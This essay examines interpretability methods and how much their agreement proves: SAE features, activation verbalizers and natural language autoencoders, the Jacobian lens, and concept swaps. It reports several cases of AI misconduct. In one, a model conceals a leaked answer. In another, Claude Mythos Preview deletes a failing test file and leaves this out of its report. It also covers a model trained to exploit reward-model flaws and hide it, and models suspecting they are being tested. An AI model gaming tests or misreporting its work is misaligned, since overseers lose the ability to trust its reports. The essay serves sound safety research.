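None of these summaries measures an effect. In the earlier table of invented effects, the token with the maximum activation contributed nothing to a plea for help. To summarise the feature's influence, we would have to multiply each activation by its gradient and add the results, which gives 0.25 for that sentence. Even this total could be wrong if the model needs the feature at only one of several tokens.

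### Testing a claim about one token

Researchers could test whether the model with the leaked answer chose its margin of error because a feature for avoiding suspicion was active where it described the margin as "tight but not implausibly tight". They could begin with the single-token test proposed for the credentials session, lowering the feature at one of those tokens to see whether the margin changes or the model discloses the leak more often.

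If nothing changed, the researchers would still need to check whether the model had the same information elsewhere. They could lower the feature at every token in the sentence, then at every earlier token where it was active. They could also lower it together with the "strategic manipulation" feature, which was active at about the same point. An attribution graph could suggest further groups, which the researchers should choose before seeing the results. Each group needs a comparison group of the same size and similar activity.

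To find out how the feature's effect travels, they would have to identify the later positions that read it. With attention frozen, removing the feature at token $t$ changes what one head adds at a later position $s$ by

$$-A_{st}\, f(h_t)\, W_O W_V d$$

This ignores the rescaling of the residual stream. The change is large only if the head attends to $t$ and its weights pick up the feature's direction. The researchers could pass the altered information to one later position at a time and leave the others unchanged. If the margin changed only when they altered the input to the token just before the number, that would be much stronger evidence linking the feature to the choice of margin than dark shading on a nearby token. They should then repeat the test with attention free to change, because the feature may also affect which tokens the model attends to.

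If lowering the feature at one token changes the margin and lowering comparison features there does not, researchers can credit that feature at that token, at least in this run. If the margin changes only when they lower the feature throughout the sentence, they can credit the feature across the sentence, but not at any single token. If they have to lower two features together to change the margin, they should credit the pair, even if one of them is much darker on the heatmap.

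## Whether other ways of reading activations agree with features

Testing a feature at a single token takes many runs, so researchers often check a reading against another method instead. When Anthropic studied the leaked answer, the active features and a tool that puts activations into words both suggested concealment. Such agreement can support a reading, but it adds less if the two methods tend to make the same mistakes.

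Suppose a concept is present at 100 of 1,000 tokens. Two methods each detect it at 80 of those tokens and wrongly report it at 90 of the other 900. With one method alone, 80 of its 170 reports are right, or 47%. If the methods make their mistakes independently, they agree on about 64 of the real cases and 9 of the others, so 88% of their joint reports are right. But if they still agree on 64 real cases and make their false reports at the same 90 tokens, 64 of 154 joint reports are right, or 42%, so their agreement is no better evidence than a report from one method alone.

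Methods that read the same activation can agree because they make the same mistake. In the painkiller messages, danger and terror occurred together, so a representation of danger could activate a "terrified" vector and also lead another method to report fear. Agreement also can't show that the model uses what the methods detect, because several methods could all correctly detect a concept that no later layer uses.

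### Putting an activation into words

Anthropic examined the leaked answer with an activation verbalizer, a language model that turns one activation vector into a description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic trains the verbalizer. Anthropic pairs it with a reconstructor, a second language model trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Together they form a natural language autoencoder. Both start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

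If $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, training minimises the average error over many activations $h$, each scaled to length 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

The verbalizer writes several descriptions $z$ of each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with smaller errors more likely. The usual measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance explained:

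$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

It is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation $\bar h$, and 1 if it is perfect. The Claude autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. For a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ended. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. So the descriptions begin as imitations of Claude's guesses, and training on reconstruction later adjusts them.

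A verbalizer can suggest ideas that nobody thought to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. Anthropic then searched the training data and found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language. These examples support the descriptions much better than a matching feature would have, because the verbalizer's errors can't affect what is in the training data.

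The descriptions also contain many invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that was not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. Repetition helps rule out random errors, but a verbalizer with a systematic bias would produce the same error at every token.

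*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, tested descriptions written by the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. A language model checked each claim against the source text and found between 76% and 93% unsupported or contradicted. Some of these claims may still be right about the model, since a text can't confirm what the model expects to come next. The descriptions were also informative, because another model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

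Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier found a roughly constant rate in the Claude models. Neither result supports the idea that better reconstruction makes the descriptions more truthful.

### Accurate reconstruction from false statements

The training objective can't tell a true description from a consistent code. Suppose the verbalizer described every text about dogs as a text about cats, and the reverse. If the reconstructor learned the same code, it would rebuild the activations just as well. In general, let $\pi$ be any one-to-one way of exchanging descriptions, and define

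$$V'(h) = \pi(V(h)), \qquad R'(z) = R(\pi^{-1}(z))$$

Then $R'(V'(h)) = R(V(h))$, so the error is the same even though every description may now be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) likewise argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and the descriptions it produced picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). But linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

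The warm start should make an arbitrary code less likely, because training begins with sensible descriptions. Researchers outside Anthropic tested how much this matters by using Anthropic's released code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one autoencoder, Claude wrote warm-start statements that were related to the text but false. Another version of Claude then judged the finished descriptions, counting a statement as plausible if it was true of the text.

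| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE after training | Plausible after warm start | Plausible after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The verbalizer with a warm start on false statements allowed almost equally good reconstruction, though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even with the ordinary warm start, training on reconstruction reduced plausibility by almost two thirds.

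Part of the explanation may be that a few true words are enough for the reconstructor. Claude usually quoted the end of the snippet correctly even when told to make everything false, and information about the last token accounts for much of the reconstruction. An autoencoder whose warm start described only the end of each snippet reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

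Training did remove statements that carried no information. In another version, Claude ended every warm-start description with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, and that sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it couldn't help tell them apart. Training won't necessarily remove a false statement that changes with the activation, because such a statement can still help distinguish activations.

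That result came from one small model and a fifth as many training documents as Anthropic used. The verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. About 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. But its reconstruction score (FVE) was only 0.61, lower than that of the Qwen verbalizer whose statements were almost all implausible. So a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that a description is true.

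Reconstruction might still help to judge individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, though the pattern was too noisy to rely on for a single description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained alongside the verbalizer. This is a better check because the independent reconstructor wasn't trained to decode any private code the other two might share, such as "cat" for dog.

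The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. The lowest expected error is $2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$, where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit a description. But the two horizontal vectors average to zero, as all four do, so the error is 2 with or without the description.

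### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces a list of words and needs no second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced it in July 2026 as a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents words along the same directions as the final one. The J-lens first estimates how the remaining layers will transform the activation:

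$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how much the final vector at position $t'$ changes when the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes slightly. Anthropic averages it over positions and a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix per layer. The J-lens then applies that matrix, followed by the usual conversion into token scores:

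$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling and $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token a score. At the top of the sorted list are the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

Suppose, in two invented dimensions, that a middle layer represents "spider" as $(1, 0)$ and later layers move it to $(0, 1)$, where $W_U$ reads it as "spider". Then

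$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the J-lens lists "spider". The logit lens would leave out $J$ and list whichever word the final layer represents as $(1, 0)$.

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer from outside Anthropic, gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, while "spider" did not appear in the logit lens until after layer 26.

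Agreement between the J-lens and a feature label can be more informative than agreement between two labels based on texts. A label usually describes what activates the feature, whereas the J-lens is built from the effects of activations on later output. But the J-lens uses average effects, so it can rank a word first in a text where the activation has no such effect.

Averaging can also hide a direction that matters. If a direction makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect on that word is zero. The pointer-like features that Hoang and colleagues studied promote different words in different prompts, so averaging could drop them from the list.

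The J-lens also does poorly with concepts that need several tokens, because each of its directions stands for a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a separate method for these. In about the first third of the layers, the J-lens lists are mostly noise. *J-Space* also reports that, in the layers where the J-lens works, combinations of about 25 J-lens directions explained at most about 10% more of the variance in the activations than random directions did. Much of what the model represents is therefore not on the list, and a word's absence from the list is weak evidence that the concept is absent from the model's activations.

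### Exchanging two concepts

Researchers can test a word on the list by exchanging it with another. Let the columns of $D$ be the J-lens directions for two words, such as "spider" and "ant". The amounts of the two directions in the activation are $c = D^{+}h$, where $D^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $D$. If $P$ exchanges the two numbers in $c$, the new activation is

$$h' = h + D(Pc - c)$$

Suppose the directions are $(1, 0, 0)$ for "spider" and $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ for "ant". An activation with 3 units of "spider", 0.5 of "ant" and an unrelated part $(0, 0, 2)$ is then $(3.3, 0.4, 2)$. After the exchange, it has 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", which gives $(2.3, 2.4, 2)$, with the unrelated part unchanged. Simply projecting the original activation onto the "ant" direction would have given 2.3 instead of 0.5, mostly because that direction overlaps with the one for "spider".

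According to *J-Space*, swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. But across 192 trials, swaps produced the matching answer in 76 (40%), or 101 (53%) at double strength. A successful swap is good evidence that the model used the concept in that run, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the model may have had the same information elsewhere.

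The most useful result for feature readings involves a passage in Spanish. When Anthropic swapped "Spanish" for "French" and asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude answered "Victor Hugo" instead of "García Márquez". With the same swap, Claude still continued the passage in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared on the J-lens list in both tasks, but only the answer about the author depended on it. Even if two methods agreed perfectly that the model represents Spanish, their agreement would not show which answer depended on that representation.

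Outside attempts to replicate the J-lens work have had mixed results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Its reviewer prefers the J-lens to the logit lens in practice, but suspects that some of the evidence has other explanations or won't hold for other models. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, also replicated some of the findings on an open model for a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. This is probably the same replication, so I would count it only once.

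*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens on the much older GPT-2, at all 11 layers tested. Both lenses add a constant to each token's score, and the post found that this constant correlates with how common the token is (0.656), so a word can rank highly partly because it is common. Removing the constant did not change which lens did better. A small old model may lack the representations that Anthropic found in Claude, but the failure is a reason to check the J-lens on each new model before relying on it.

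### Signs that the model suspects a test

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview compares methods for detecting whether the model represents its situation as a test. Anthropic applied a verbalizer to the activations at the colon after "Assistant" in its automated audits, leaving out scenarios that openly mentioned evaluation. It then graded whether the descriptions contained phrases such as "safety evaluation context", and graded the model's replies separately.

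In 83.0% of the audit turns, neither the descriptions nor the replies contained signs of suspicion. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. The remaining 7.6% showed some awareness of a test, and in most of these the model did not mention it. For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions. Seven of them, about 0.3%, had a description that suggested a test, and the model never mentioned one.

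The difference suggests that the verbalizer responds to something real in the audits. But the audits were also more dramatic than coding sessions (in one, a user of an illegal marketplace tried to buy weapons-grade uranium), so a verbalizer that tended to describe any dramatic conversation as a test could produce the same difference. Anthropic accepts that false alarms may be more common in high-stakes real use.

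Similar work on Claude Opus 4.6 partly addresses this worry. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real conversations flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts, and the verbalizer's descriptions rarely suggested a test there either. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Descriptions then suggested a test less often or equally often in all eleven, though some of the changes were too small to distinguish from noise.

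In the same study's blackmail scenario, though, the verbalizer detected suspicion of a test less often than the model stated it. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the model's remark did not mention a test.

For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also built a contrast vector from prompts that did or did not call the situation a test. The vector was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged, and printed four of them, each with a vector activation in the top 5%. But if the verbalizer flags 7.6% of turns and the two methods are unrelated, both would still flag about $0.05 \times 0.076 = 0.4\%$ of turns, so four selected examples are little evidence that the methods agree. Anthropic would need to show that joint flags are much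 more common than that.

The weak correlation doesn't show which method is wrong. The prompts for the contrast vector stated that the situation was a test, so the vector may detect that statement and miss an unspoken suspicion. The verbalizer may also have inferred a test from other information in the activation. It began as a version of Claude Mythos Preview, so it could recognize the same signs of a test as the model and add a suspicion that the activation did not contain.

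### Signs that the model has a grader in mind

Features and verbalizers disagreed more clearly about grading. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and did not mention this in its report. It wrote nothing about being graded, but the descriptions at about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, for example "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'".

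An SAE feature for self-aware rule-breaking was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer because its descriptions mentioned grading at so many tokens, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned such a feature. This is plausible because SAEs can lack features for things the model represents, and absorption can keep existing features inactive.

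But the verbalizer could have described a worry about penalties even if the model was not considering any, because the prompt already contained information about grading. It said that most of the reward would come from making the failing tests pass. The number of descriptions doesn't rule this out, since one verbalizer wrote them all. Anthropic also says it did not test whether awareness of a grader affected the model's output in this case. So the descriptions are some evidence that the model represented grading, but they don't show that it deleted the file because of grading.

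Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they could change a model's answer by editing descriptions of its activations. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers then took descriptions of the activation at one token in the system prompt and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and steered at that token with the difference between the two reconstructed activations. Odd answers were more common with this steering than with a random vector of the same kind.

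This goes beyond agreement, because the edited description predicted a change in behaviour without mentioning odd numbers as the answer. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. For the deleted test, the equivalent experiment would be to remove the worry about penalties from the description and see whether the model still deleted the file.

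### Comparisons where the answer is known

Disagreements are easier to resolve when researchers have put the information into the model themselves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned about supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers from invented documents, including a fictional Oxford study. It had also learned to exploit these flaws and hide that it was doing so. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned biased scoring and sometimes named the study.

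The researchers knew that the idea was in the model, so here the SAE had missed something real. But they had started the verbalizer as a copy of the same trained model, so it could have named the Oxford study from its own training instead of reading it from the activation. One could check this by giving the verbalizer activations from a version of Claude that was never trained on the documents. If it still named the study, the information came from the verbalizer.

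The layer also mattered. A verbalizer trained on activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not the general idea. Two methods that read different layers can therefore disagree even when both are right.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) presents several tests with known answers for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In some, the model kept a secret word or the researchers injected a concept into its activations. In others, the answer was a fact about a text, such as the writer's native language. Qwen usually identified these facts more accurately from the verbalizer's descriptions than from the text, so the descriptions revealed information that the model had but did not report when asked.

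Performance on every test improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing some things, such as how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. When Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that were true of the text, the descriptions became substantially more accurate but revealed injected concepts less often. Checking claims against the text can therefore make a verbalizer's descriptions of the text more accurate without making them better at revealing what the text doesn't contain.

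In one of their tests, the verbalizer's description had to show whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The researchers could check this by removing the hint and asking again. Longer training or a better design barely changed performance on this test. Bazzani and Mossing also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change the model's behaviour.

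Researchers could test how strongly agreement between methods supports a reading by planting a concept in some runs and leaving it out of otherwise similar ones. The runs should include difficult cases, such as dramatic conversations that the model has no reason to consider a test. They could then apply an SAE feature, a contrast vector, a verbalizer and the J-lens at the same layer and tokens, and count how often the methods make the same mistake. If two methods each have a 10% false-alarm rate, both should raise a false alarm in about 1% of the runs without the concept if their errors are independent, and in up to 10% if they share errors.

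The cases where only one method reports the concept would also show whether silent features or invented descriptions are more common. Planted concepts are probably stronger and clearer than natural ones, though, so error rates may be higher on ordinary transcripts. To learn whether the methods can detect when the model uses a concept, researchers would also need runs in which the model represents the planted concept but its answer doesn't depend on it, as with Claude's continuation of the Spanish passage.
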